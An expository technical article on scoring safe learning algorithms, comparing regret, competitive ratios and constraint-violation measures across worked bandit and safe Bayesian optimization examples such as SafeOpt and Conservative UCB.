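# Measuring the Cost of Caution in Safe Learning: Regret, Competitive Ratios and Violation Counts

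## What is a cautious learner, and what can it be scored on?

Safe learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with algorithms that learn by trial and error when some trials do harm. A clinical trial may assign doses before anyone knows which are toxic. An electricity company may test prices on its customers while keeping the load on the grid within limits. The algorithm, or learner, can lower the chance of harm by avoiding options it knows little about. But then some patients get a weaker drug than they could have had, and the company spends more to run its grid. A learner is cautious to the extent that it gives up reward to keep its risk under a limit.

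Researchers score such learners on performance and constraint satisfaction, which *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (2025) names as the central metrics of the field. Performance scores measure the learner's reward against that of a comparator, an action or policy used as a benchmark. Regret is the difference between the two rewards, and the competitive ratio is one divided by the other. Constraint satisfaction scores record how often or how far the learner went over the limit.

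### The bandit problem with a safety limit

Most of the theory starts from the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with different payoffs. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets out the basic version, in which a learner has a fixed list of actions ("arms") and plays for T rounds, where T is the horizon. In each round it picks one action and receives a random reward from that action's fixed distribution. The average of that distribution is the action's mean reward, which the learner does not know at the start. The learner sees only the reward of the action it picked, so it has to explore, spending rounds on actions it is unsure about to find out whether they are better.

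In *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022), every play produces a noisy harm signal between 0 and 1 as well as a reward. The average of that signal is the action's mean risk. If the signal records only whether harm occurred, the mean risk is the probability of harm. An action a with mean reward μ(a) and mean risk ν(a) is safe when ν(a) ≤ α, where α is the safety limit. The learner knows α but not the risks.

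It can estimate them. After n plays of an action, the observed average lies close to the true mean, and statistics supplies the margin of error. Slivkins uses a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}},$$

the confidence radius. For a number of plays fixed in advance, the true mean falls within this distance of the observed average with probability at least 1 − 2/T⁴. The band from one radius below the average to one radius above it is the confidence interval, and it narrows as plays accumulate.

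A cautious algorithm plays an action only if the upper end of the interval for that action's risk is below the limit. The algorithms that Chen and colleagues propose use the lower end instead, so they keep an action available as long as it might still be safe. The two rules can behave very differently early on, but they give similar results once the intervals are narrow.

### Why ignorance costs either reward or safety

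Suppose a learner has a risk limit of 0.10 and two actions. It knows that action A earns 0.50 per round with a risk of 0.02. Action B earns 0.70, but its risk could be either 0.08 or 0.30. As long as the learner plays only A, it sees the same data in either case, so it cannot tell from the data whether B is safe. Never playing B loses 0.20 per round if B is safe, while playing B to find out breaks the limit if it is unsafe. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) builds a proof from a pair of indistinguishable cases like this, for constraints that vary over time and that the learner observes with noise.

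The same difficulty arises in constrained Markov decision processes, a richer model in which actions also change the state of the world. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) points out that, without further assumptions, a learner cannot know that an action is unsafe until it has tried it at least once. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) proves that a learner that must be safe in every round can never leave the known safe set if, for every action outside it, some constraint fits everything the learner could observe inside the set but makes that action unsafe. If the best safe action lies outside the set, the learner loses at least a fixed amount per round, and its total loss grows in proportion to T.

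A learner that never explores therefore commits no safety violations, but its loss keeps growing. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes the manager of a fictional company who sees this as a chicken-and-egg problem: the company cannot let an algorithm experiment with its website because the experiments may lose too much revenue, but it cannot improve the website without them.

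Prior knowledge breaks the deadlock. Bollini, Genalti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Replicable Constrained Bandits* that the first rounds are critical because the learner does not yet have the information to choose safely. To meet the constraints in every round, it must know beforehand a strategy that satisfies them with room to spare. Their algorithm mixes that strategy with the one it is trying out. For example, action A's risk of 0.02 is 0.08 below the limit of 0.1. A learner that plays B with probability 0.08 and A otherwise has an expected risk of at most 0.92 × 0.02 + 0.08 × 1 = 0.0984, even if B is certain to do harm. This learner can explore B and stay within the limit, provided the limit applies to the expected risk of the random choice.

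In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study a learner that can either act or abstain, where acting can cause an arbitrarily large loss. If every situation is far outside its experience, no learner can guarantee that its average loss per round goes to zero, and the best choice is to abstain every time.

### The scores and their formulas

Regret is the comparator's total reward minus the learner's. If the comparator is a single action c and the learner plays action a_t in round t, then

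$$R(T) = T\,\mu(c) - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(a_t).$$

The formula uses mean rewards, so luck in individual rounds does not affect it; Wu and colleagues call this version pseudo-regret. The textbook comparator is the action with the highest mean reward. With a safety limit, most authors instead use the safe optimum, the best action among those that truly satisfy the limit. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019) use it in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, and *Safety by Design* (2026) describes it as the typical choice where the limit binds in every round.

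Theorists care more about how regret grows than about its size. Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that the average regret per round tends to zero. Wu and colleagues regard an agent whose regret is not sublinear as failing to learn. A common target is regret proportional to √T. A run a thousand times longer then has only about 32 times the regret, so the average regret per round falls by a factor of about 32.

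The competitive ratio comes from the study of online algorithms, which must act before they have seen the whole of their input. Andrew, Barman and colleagues (2015), in *A Tale of Two Metrics*, set it beside regret for problems where the aim is to keep costs low. There, it is the largest ratio, over all inputs, between the algorithm's cost and that of an offline optimum that sees the entire input in advance. For rewards the fraction works the other way and the worst case is the smallest value:

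$$\text{competitive ratio} = \min_{\text{inputs}} \frac{\text{learner's total reward}}{\text{offline optimum's total reward}}.$$

The competitive ratio divides where regret subtracts, and it also uses a different comparator. Standard regret compares the learner with one fixed action for the whole run, while the competitive ratio compares it with an offline optimum that may switch actions from round to round as the input changes.

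Three measures of violation are computed from the excess ν(a_t) − α in round t, which is negative when the learner has slack.

$$\text{signed violation total} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\nu(a_t)-\alpha\big)$$

$$\text{positive-part violation total} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\{0,\ \nu(a_t)-\alpha\}$$

$$\text{unsafe-round count} = \text{number of rounds with } \nu(a_t)>\alpha$$

In the signed total, slack in one round offsets excess in another. With the positive-part total, the learner cannot recover from large early violations by playing very safe policies later, as Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*. The unsafe-round count, which Chen and colleagues track, ignores the size of a violation, so going over the limit by 0.01 counts as much as going over by 0.20.

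### Three learners on one problem

A small example makes the scores concrete. The risk limit is 0.10 and the horizon is 1,000 rounds. There are three actions:

| Action | Mean reward | Mean risk | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the default action) | 0.50 | 0.02 | yes |
| B (the safe optimum) | 0.70 | 0.08 | yes |
| C | 0.90 | 0.30 | no |

Three learners face this problem. "Default" plays A in every round. "Careful" plays A 200 times and B 800 times. "Bold" plays C 80 times and B 920 times.

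These are counts of plays, and the example doesn't specify how each learner chose its plays. A real algorithm could plausibly produce Bold's counts. Under the confidence bounds that Chen and colleagues use, a learner whose observations of C matched its true risk would drop C after roughly 80 plays. Careful's counts are harder to produce. B's risk is only 0.02 below the limit, and shrinking Slivkins's confidence radius to 0.02 takes about 34,500 plays of B, far more than the whole horizon. Careful must have had outside information, such as data from an earlier trial.

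| Score | Default | Careful | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 500 | 660 | 716 |
| Regret against B | 200 | 40 | −16 |
| Regret against C | 400 | 240 | 184 |
| Reward as a fraction of B's | 0.71 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| Unsafe rounds | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Expected harms | 20 | 68 | 97.6 |

All rewards and harms are expected values. For example, Careful earns 200 × 0.50 + 800 × 0.70 = 660, while choosing B in all 1,000 rounds would have earned 700.

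Bold ranks first and Default last on every score built from reward alone. Bold's regret against B is negative because C gives more reward than the comparator, which is not allowed to use C. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, warn that a learner can make its regret small this way, by playing high-reward policies that break the constraint. Their remedy is to count only the rounds in which the learner falls short of the comparator. That raises Bold's regret from −16 to 0, which is still lower than Careful's 40.

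Switching the comparator from B to C adds 200 to every learner's regret, so their ranking stays the same. It makes Careful look worse, raising its regret from 40 to 240, although no learner that kept to the limit in every round could have earned the extra 200. The fractions in the fourth row don't change the ranking either, because on a single problem a ratio and a difference with the same comparator always rank learners the same way. These fractions are not competitive ratios, which would require the worst case over all inputs.

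The safety scores reverse this result, but in different ways. Default and Careful tie at zero unsafe rounds, a score that doesn't reflect the 160 more that Careful earned. Default has the fewest expected harms, and Careful has more than three times as many, although it never exceeds the limit. Even Bold's 97.6 expected harms are below the 100 expected from a learner exactly at the limit for 1,000 rounds.

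Combining reward and safety into one number still requires a judgment about how much each matters. Chen and colleagues score each round by the shortfall in reward against the safe optimum or the excess in risk, whichever is larger, so a lower total is better. Default gets 200, Careful 40 and Bold 16. Bold still does best because its 80 rounds at an excess of 0.20 add up to less than Careful's 200 rounds at a shortfall of 0.20. The formula treats a unit of excess risk as equal to a unit of lost reward, but someone running a drug trial might not weigh them equally.

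Suppose instead that each harm cancels h units of reward. Default then nets 500 − 20h, Careful 660 − 68h and Bold 716 − 97.6h. Bold is best when h is below about 1.9, Careful is best between about 1.9 and 3.3, and Default, which never explored, is best above that. The best choice therefore depends on h, which a risk limit of 0.10 does not by itself determine.

Default's regret of 200 is the hardest entry to interpret. If Default could have established that B was safe while staying within the limit, it was too cautious and could have avoided most of the 200. If it could not, every learner that respected the limit would have lost the same 200, and the figure measures the difficulty of the problem. The table is identical in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a score that counts only the regret from avoidable caution.

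## Which comparison is fair: the best action, the best safe action or the best reachable one?

Default's regret is 200 against action B, 400 against action C and zero against action A. Which figure is fair depends on what the comparator knows and what it may do, because these determine how much of the lost reward counts against the learner. Six candidates are worth telling apart:

| Comparator | What it knows | What it may do | Losses that count as regret |
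|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained best action | all rewards | anything, safe or not | the price of the limit, of ignorance and of needless caution |
| Safe optimum | all rewards and risks | repeat one truly safe action | the price of ignorance and of needless caution |
| Clairvoyant policy under the learner's own constraint | all rewards and risks | whatever the constraint allows | the same, with the constraint read exactly as the learner must read it |
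| Reachable safe optimum | the best action within safe reach | repeat that action | the price of exploring, and of failing to explore |
| Default action | one acceptable action | repeat it | only earnings below the default |
| Bayes-optimal strategy | a prior and its own observations | whatever the learner may do | needless loss only |

In the running example, C earns 900, of which 200 comes from ignoring the limit. Regret against C therefore helps someone decide whether the limit is worth losing that 200, but it overstates the loss of a learner that has to obey the limit.

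Comparing the learner with B leaves out the reward lost to the limit itself. In many cases, a clairvoyant policy under the same constraint would also play only B, but this depends on how the constraint is worded. If the limit applies to the expected risk of a random choice, the clairvoyant policy can choose C with probability 1/11 and B otherwise. Its expected risk is exactly 0.10, and it earns about 718 over the run, 18 more than B.

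A stricter constraint lowers the comparator's performance. In the drug-dosing model of *Safety by Design*, the toxicity a patient actually experiences must stay under the limit with high probability, and both the average toxicity and its random variation grow with the dose. The comparator knows the average for every patient but must leave the same margin for random variation as the learner. Suppose the limit is 0.40, and a full dose has an average toxicity of 0.50 and needs a further margin of 0.25. A comparator that had to meet the limit only on average could deliver 0.40/0.50, or 80%, of the full effect. One that also leaves the margin can deliver 0.40/0.75, or 53%. The learner's regret doesn't include this difference, because the comparator must leave the margin too.

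The default action, A, is the least demanding comparator in the example. Careful's regret against A is −160, so it earned 160 more than it would have by never trying anything new. An operator can use this comparison to see whether learning gained more than it lost, but Default has zero regret simply because it always plays A.

### Swapping comparators in one environment

Switching from B to C left the ranking of the three learners unchanged, and the same holds for any two fixed actions, c and d. Score one learner against each. Its own reward appears in both regrets and cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

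$$R_d(T)-R_c(T)=T\mu(d)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(a_t)-T\mu(c)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(a_t)=T\big(\mu(d)-\mu(c)\big).$$

Nothing on the right depends on the learner. Changing the comparator adds the same constant to everyone's regret, so it cannot change the ranking or the distance between any two learners. The running example shows this:

| Comparator | Comparator's total | Default's regret | Careful's regret | Bold's regret |
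|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 900 | 400 | 240 | 184 |
| Mixture of B and C | 718 | 218 | 58 | 2 |
| B | 700 | 200 | 40 | −16 |
| A | 500 | 0 | −160 | −216 |

In every row, Default's regret is 160 higher than Careful's, and Careful's is 56 higher than Bold's. A weaker comparator than C would therefore not improve the cautious learners' ranking, although critics who call regret against C unfair to them are right about its size.

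The choice of comparator can change whether regret is sublinear. Suppose a learner's regret against B grows like √T. After a million rounds it is about 1,000, or 0.001 per round. Against C, the same learner's regret is about 201,000, and its average per round tends to 0.20 instead of zero. By the usual standard, the learner succeeds against B and fails against C, even though its choices are the same. Sublinear regret against a higher-reward comparator implies sublinear regret against a lower-reward one, but the reverse does not hold.

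The choice of comparator can change how learners rank when the score is not a plain sum, as with the shortfall-only regret of Pandit and colleagues. Compare a learner that plays C 600 times and A 400 times with one that always plays B. Measured against C, the mixed learner's shortfalls total 160 and the other learner's total 200, so the mixed learner does better. Measured against B, the totals are 80 and 0, and the order reverses.

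Theorists usually report worst-case regret, which is the highest regret over a set of possible environments. Changing the comparator can reverse the ranking of learners on this measure too, because it shifts regret by a different amount in each environment and so can change which environment is worst for each learner.

The proof also assumes that every learner is measured against the same comparator. This assumption fails when the comparator's result depends on situations the learner has created. It can also fail for the reachable safe optimum, because what is reachable depends on the learner's starting point and assumptions.

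### How SafeOpt defines what is reachable

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced the reachable comparator and an algorithm called SafeOpt. One application was choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for the injured spinal cord, where a bad pattern can be painful. Similar patterns tend to have similar effects, so a learner can start from a pattern known to be safe and gradually try patterns less like it.

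The construction needs three ingredients. The seed set contains the options known to be safe at the start. The Lipschitz constant L is a limit on how fast the safety value can change between neighboring options. The accuracy ε is the error that remains after the learner has tried an option many times. Sui and colleagues put the safety threshold on the reward itself, but the same construction works for a separate risk. From a set S of safe options, one step reaches

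$$R_\varepsilon(S)=S\cup\{x:\ \nu(x')+\varepsilon+L\,|x-x'|\le\alpha\ \text{ for some } x'\in S\}.$$

An option x joins the set if the highest risk it could have, given the measurements at some safe option x′, is within the limit α. The learner applies this rule to the growing set until no new options join. The best option in the final set is the reachable safe optimum.

Consider a machine with eleven settings and a risk limit of 0.10:

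| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean risk | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mean reward | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Settings 0 to 4 and 8 to 10 are safe, and those in between are unsafe. The learner knows at the start that setting 0 is safe and that risk changes by at most 0.04 from one setting to the next. It can measure risk to within 0.01.

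1. At setting 0 the risk is 0.02. Setting 1 could have a risk of at most 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.07, so it joins. Setting 2 could reach 0.11, so it has to wait.
2. After measuring setting 1, the learner can bound the risk of setting 2 at 0.08, and setting 2 joins.
3. After measuring setting 2, it can bound the risk of setting 3 at 0.09, and setting 3 joins.
4. From setting 3 the bound for setting 4 is 0.06 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.11. That is over the limit, and the expansion stops.

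The reachable safe optimum is setting 3, which earns 0.60. The safe optimum is setting 9, which earns 0.80. Setting 4 is out of reach only because of measurement error. Settings 8 to 10 would be out of reach even with perfect measurements, because every path to them from setting 0 crosses the unsafe stretch.

Sui and colleagues drop the global optimum as a comparator for this reason. They argue that an algorithm that can learn the function only to within ε will never establish that an option outside the final set is safe. SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts untried options from tried ones, with a margin of error for each prediction. In each round it tries the option with the widest margin of error among the certified options that might be the best or might help to enlarge the set. With high probability every trial is safe, and after a finite number of rounds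 the algorithm can identify an option within ε of the reachable safe optimum.

Dharmaputra, Reckinger and colleagues (2024), in *BOATS*, ran into the problem of separate safe regions while adapting SafeOpt to control pressure pulsations in gas turbines. They built a test problem with one control parameter, safe from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15. SafeOpt started in the lower region and found the best point there, but it never reached the true optimum at 14. According to their formula, the quantity to be minimized is about 101 at the best point of the lower region and about −155 at 14. SafeOpt therefore ends with almost no regret per trial measured against the best point it could reach, but about 256 per trial measured against the best safe point. It could have reached the optimum if its starting set had included points nearby.

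Comparing an algorithm with the best reachable action can still reveal needless caution. Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on 100 random functions, starting from 100 different safe points on each, and measured regret as the gap between the reachable optimum and the best point found so far. They also tested a simpler safe algorithm that always picks the most promising certified option. It did worse than SafeOpt on average because it sometimes skipped poor options at the edge of the certified set that would have allowed it to certify better ones. A third algorithm, with no safety rule, had negative regret for the same reason as Bold.

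### The dispute over the starting set

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, object that SafeOpt's comparator varies with the seed set. They compare the learner with the best option that clears the safety limit by at least ε, whether or not a chain of safe steps leads to it. On the eleven-setting machine, that option is setting 9.

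Their objection is sound. Adding setting 10 to the seed set brings settings 9 and 8 within reach, which raises the comparator from 0.60 to 0.80 per round. The regret of a learner that stays at setting 3 then rises from zero to 0.20 per round, even though the learner is no more cautious than before. One could say, however, that it now ignores information it was given.

The assumed Lipschitz constant causes a worse problem. Suppose a second learner assumes that risk could change by 0.08 per setting, which is true but needlessly pessimistic. From setting 0, the best bound it can put on the risk of setting 1 is 0.11, so its reachable set never grows. It stays at setting 0, earns 0.50 per round and has no regret against its own reachable optimum. The learner that assumed 0.04 eventually earns 0.60 per round, but it has some regret from the rounds it took to get there. If each learner is scored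 against its own reachable set, the more cautious one scores better despite earning less. The comparison is sound only if the evaluator uses the same seed set, Lipschitz constant and accuracy for all the learners.

Designers have good reasons to make pessimistic assumptions. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that the theoretically valid margins of error are often too wide to use and can stop exploration completely, so existing implementations of SafeOpt-type algorithms rely on shortcuts. In their 10,000 runs of SafeOpt on one function with a common shortcut, 2,862 broke the safety limit. A designer who wants to avoid such violations will tend to choose wide margins and large constants. But *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a paper on mobile networks, warns that a poor starting set combined with a conservative exploration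 setting can leave the algorithm stuck near where it began.

The comparator of Amani and colleagues has the opposite fault. Every learner that starts at setting 0, knows only the Lipschitz constant and tries only settings it can prove safe will lose at least 0.20 per round against setting 9, so its regret is linear however well it explores. An evaluator who saw only that the regret was linear could not tell a learner that explored every setting it could safely reach from one that never left setting 0.

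Amani and colleagues avoid this by assuming more about the seed set. Their algorithm first samples it at random, and the set must be varied enough for those samples to show that the optimum is safe. The variety needed depends on the shape of the constraint. If risk is a straight-line function of the setting, accurate measurements at settings 0 and 1 determine it everywhere, and no second safe region can lie beyond an unsafe one. For linear constraints in general, the required number of seed options grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. For a common model of smooth but otherwise flexible functions, the number sufficient for their proof grows at least exponentially with the dimension.

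In their own experiments, the ranking of the algorithms changed with the seed set, even though the comparator was always the best safe option, reachable or not. They ran several algorithms for 500 rounds on problems with 100 options. With a small seed set, their algorithm did poorly. With a medium seed set, StageOpt, a two-phase relative of SafeOpt, did well by comparison. With a large seed set, their algorithm beat both StageOpt and a version of SafeOpt, whose reachable sets did not include the optimum.

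Their margin ε also affects the measured regret. In the running example, B's risk is only 0.02 below the limit, so if ε is 0.05, B no longer qualifies, A becomes the comparator, and Default's regret falls from 200 to zero.

The structure of the problem sometimes determines which comparison is fair. Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, study problems in which risk rises steadily with one variable, such as the dose of a drug, and the lowest value of that variable is always safe. For any given values of the other variables, the safe doses then form one unbroken range starting at zero, so no safe region lies beyond an unsafe one. They can therefore measure regret against the best safe option anywhere. In *Safety by Design*, signal and noise also shrink together as the dose falls, so the learner can find out as much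 about a patient's response from a small positive dose as from a large one.

A backup controller can also enlarge the reachable set. *GoSafe* (2021) is an algorithm for robots with a backup controller that can take over in the middle of a trial, which makes some trials outside the certified set acceptable. Its guarantee still covers only the optimum of its own reachable set, and extends to the global optimum only where the two coincide. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) still uses the reachable optimum as its target, because a learner confined to its certified set can hope to find the best option only in part of the domain.

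When neither assumption can be taken for granted, reporting regret against both comparators is more informative than choosing one. Suppose a learner stays at setting 0 for 1,000 rounds and its regret against setting 9 is 300. Of this, 200 comes from the gap between settings 9 and 3, which no learner with the same starting knowledge could have closed safely. The other 100 comes from the gap between settings 3 and 0, and the learner could have avoided most of it.

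### The best strategy with no more information

"Most of it" is still imprecise, because the reachable safe optimum uses the best setting from the first round. A real learner needs rounds to find that setting and can lose a lot of reward during them. Losalka and Scarlett point out that enlarging the safe set may require trying many options with very low rewards. On the eleven-setting machine, each step outward happens to give a higher reward than the last, but in general some of the regret against the reachable optimum is unavoidable because the learner has to find it.

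To avoid penalizing the learner for what it didn't know at the start, an evaluator needs a comparator that starts with no more information than the learner. The comparator must be a strategy rather than a fixed action, because it has to react to what it observes. To define it, the evaluator specifies a prior, which assigns a probability to each way the world might be. The comparator is then the Bayes-optimal strategy, which has the highest expected total reward under that prior among all strategies that obey the safety rule and use only their own observations.

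Suppose again that B's risk is either 0.08 or 0.30. The learner may not play B until it has proof that B is safe. It also has an option D, a weak version of B that is safe in both cases but earns only 0.30. Assume that exactly 100 plays of D settle the question and that nothing else provides any information. The totals over 1,000 rounds are:

| Strategy | If B is safe | If B is unsafe | Average at even odds |
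|---|---|---|---|
| Always play A | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Test with D, then play the better safe action | 660 | 480 | 570 |
| Informed oracle | 700 | 500 | 600 |

At even odds, the Bayes-optimal strategy is to test. It falls 30 short of the informed oracle on average, and no permitted strategy can do better. A learner that always plays A falls 100 short on average. So 30 of its expected regret comes from not knowing what the oracle knows, and the other 70 comes from needless caution.

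Now suppose the prior probability that B is safe is only 5%. Testing B earns 0.05 × 660 + 0.95 × 480 = 489 on average, which is less than the 500 from always playing A, so never exploring is Bayes-optimal. The learner's expected regret against the informed oracle is 0.05 × 200 = 10, and no policy without the oracle's information can lower it.

Default's regret of 200 can therefore reflect either a fault or reasonable caution, even if B is safe. Here, testing is worthwhile when the probability that B is safe exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. Over 10,000 rounds, the test still loses 20, but a favorable result gains 1,980 instead of 180, so testing is worthwhile at any probability above about 1%. A learner that will run for a long time therefore needs a much lower prior probability that B is safe to justify never exploring.

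The constant-shift argument still applies to averages over a fixed prior. Switching the benchmark from the informed oracle to the Bayes-optimal strategy subtracts 30 from every learner's expected regret, so the ranking doesn't change. An expected regret of zero now means no avoidable loss. However, the Bayes-optimal strategy is best only on average. When B is unsafe, always playing A earns 20 more, because the test was wasted.

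Finding the exact Bayes-optimal strategy is practical only for small problems, and that strategy depends on the prior. A designer who chooses a pessimistic prior can make almost any refusal to explore look optimal, just as a large Lipschitz constant can shrink the reachable set to its starting point. It is therefore better for the evaluator to choose the prior, before seeing how the learner behaves.

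## What does caution cost when a safe default is known?

An operator often has a default action with a long record behind it, such as the standard drug or the current version of a website. Besides serving as a comparator, the default can set a floor under the learner's earnings. Wu and colleagues turned this idea into a constraint and called the resulting problem the conservative bandit. At every round, the learner must have earned at least a fraction 1 − α of what the default would have earned by then:

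$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu(a_s)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,t\,\mu_0\qquad\text{for every } t\le T.$$

Here μ₀ is the default's mean reward, and α, which was the risk limit in earlier sections, is the share of μ₀ that the operator is prepared to lose. The manager in the paper's example can afford to lose 10% of revenue at any time, so α is 0.1. The floor applies only to reward, and limiting a separate, unknown risk is a harder problem.

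### How Conservative UCB saves up for exploration

The learner's budget is the amount by which its earnings exceed the floor:

$$Z_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu(a_s)-(1-\alpha)\,t\,\mu_0.$$

Playing the default for a round adds αμ₀ to the budget. Playing a worse action can reduce it, and the constraint holds as long as the budget never falls below zero. The learner can't compute the budget exactly because it doesn't know the new actions' mean rewards, but it can compute a lower bound from its confidence intervals.

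The algorithm of Wu and colleagues, Conservative UCB, builds on a standard method called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". UCB always plays the action whose confidence interval has the highest upper end, which favors actions that look good or that it has rarely tried. Conservative UCB adds a check. In each round it does the following:

1. It computes a confidence interval for the mean reward of every new action.
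2. It picks the action that UCB would play.
3. It computes what the budget would be after playing that action, valuing every play of a new action, past or proposed, at the lower end of its interval.
4. If the result is zero or more, it plays the action. Otherwise it plays the default.

Suppose the default earns 0.5 per round and α is 0.1. The floor rises by 0.45 per round, so each default round adds 0.05 to the budget. An untried action might earn nothing, so the algorithm needs a budget of 0.45 before it can play one, which takes nine default rounds.

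| Round | Action | Guaranteed total | Floor | Guaranteed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | ninth default play | 4.50 | 4.05 | 0.45 |
| 10 | first exploratory play | 4.50 | 4.50 | 0 |
| 19 | eighteenth default play | 9.00 | 8.55 | 0.45 |
| 20 | second exploratory play | 9.00 | 9.00 | 0 |

The algorithm explores once every ten rounds until the lower end of some new action's interval rises above zero. Suppose there are four new actions, one with a mean of 0.6 and three with means of 0.4. Suppose also that the algorithm uses the tighter of the two intervals that Wu and colleagues propose, the error probability is 1/10,000 and the observed averages equal the true means. The best action then needs 48 plays before the lower end of its interval rises above zero. By that point the algorithm has made about 130 exploratory plays and nearly 1,200 default plays. Compared with playing the best action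 every time, the default plays have lost about 120 in reward and the exploratory plays about 16, so most of the early regret comes from caution.

The pace then increases because the algorithm revalues all its past plays whenever an interval narrows. After about 200 plays of the best action, each further play raises the guaranteed total by more than 0.45, so the algorithm no longer needs plays of the safe default to offset it.

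### How much regret the floor adds

With high probability, Conservative UCB satisfies the constraint in every round and has regret of order

$$\sqrt{TKL}+\frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

where K is the number of new actions and L is a factor that grows no faster than the logarithm of the horizon. The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB, and the second is the price of the constraint. The two terms are added because the floor matters mainly at the start. The permitted loss, αμ₀t, grows in proportion to time, while an ordinary learner's shortfall grows roughly like √t. Sooner or later the permitted loss is larger, and the learner rarely needs the default again.

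BudgetFirst, a simpler method that Wu and colleagues use for comparison, plays the default until it has saved enough budget to cover the worst regret that ordinary UCB could have over the entire run, and only then starts to learn. The waiting time is that worst-case regret divided by αμ₀, so the constraint multiplies the regret bound by 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the example. If the constant in the UCB bound is 1, the worst-case regret over 10,000 rounds is about 680, and BudgetFirst would have to play the default for about 13,500 rounds, which is longer than the run.

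No algorithm can do much better than Conservative UCB in the worst case. Wu and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that satisfies the constraint, some set of mean rewards makes its expected regret at least

$$\max\left\{\frac{K}{51.5\,\alpha\mu_0},\ \frac{\sqrt{KT}}{7.2}\right\},$$

provided μ₀ isn't too close to 0 or 1. This matches the upper bound except for constants and the factor L. In the example, the first term is 1.6 and the second is 28, so the unavoidable regret comes mostly from ordinary learning. The constraint's term becomes the larger one only when α is below about 0.6%.

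These bounds describe how regret grows but are a poor guide to its size. In the example, the upper bound with all constants included is about 6,500 over 10,000 rounds, while always playing the default would give a regret of only 1,000.

The penalty also depends on how good the default is, because each default round loses only the gap between the default and the best action. If the best action earned 0.51 instead of 0.60, 2,000 default rounds would lose 20 instead of 200. Under the bound that Wu and colleagues derive for specific mean rewards, the penalty stays modest even when α is very small if the default is nearly optimal and most of the other actions are clearly worse, because the algorithm discards those quickly. Not knowing the default's mean reward only raises one constant in this bound from 6 to 7.

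### When the floor applies only at the end

The lower-bound proof uses the constraint only at the final round. An operator who checks only the final total against the floor therefore can't get a better worst-case guarantee, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, than one who checks the total in every round.

The difference shows up in simulations. Wu and colleagues tested the example above, where the default has a mean reward of 0.5 and the new actions have mean rewards of 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, averaging about 4,000 runs for each data point. They varied α with the horizon fixed at 10,000 rounds, and in another experiment varied the horizon with α fixed at 0.1. Conservative UCB did worse as the constraint tightened, but in long runs it came close to ordinary UCB. The version that had to learn the default's mean reward did only slightly worse than the version that knew it.

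They also tested Unbalanced MOSS, an algorithm designed to have especially low regret against one chosen action. It could explore early, which gave it an advantage over Conservative UCB, but it fell below the floor in those early rounds. Protection in the early rounds adds regret that isn't reflected in the worst-case bound.

The known penalty is larger in the adversarial setting, where rewards follow no fixed distribution and may change in the least favorable way. Wu and colleagues assume that the default still gives a constant reward, and they run a standard adversarial algorithm whenever the budget allows. The penalty grows from KL/(αμ₀) to KL²/(αμ₀)², so with αμ₀ = 0.05 the factor of 20 becomes 400. With their constants, the penalty term for four new actions and 10,000 rounds is about 90 million, which makes the bound useless for a run of that length. They leave open whether the problem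 is harder or whether a better algorithm or proof would remove the difference.

### Why low regret to one action raises regret to the others

*The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) introduced Unbalanced MOSS and explains why the constraint increases regret. Lattimore considers a separate worst-case regret for each action, which is the most the learner could lose compared with playing that action throughout. The Pareto frontier is the set of combinations of these regrets in which none can be lowered without raising another. If one action's worst-case regret is B, some other action's must be at least of order KT/B, where K now counts all the actions.

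Suppose the default is the best action and a rival is worse by ε. Telling them apart takes about 1/ε² plays of the rival, each losing ε, so the total loss is about 1/ε. A learner that may lose at most B to the default can therefore detect only gaps larger than about 1/B. If the rival is actually better by slightly less than that, the learner never finds out and loses nearly T/B over T rounds. With more rivals, the learner must test all of them without losing more than B in total.

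With five actions and 10,000 rounds, and ignoring constant factors, a learner that treats the actions alike can keep its regret relative to each at about 200. Reducing its regret relative to the default to 20 raises its regret relative to each of the others to about 2,000. Reducing it to 4 raises the others to 10,000, which equals the number of rounds. In general, if regret relative to one action stays constant, regret relative to all the others must grow linearly with the number of rounds.

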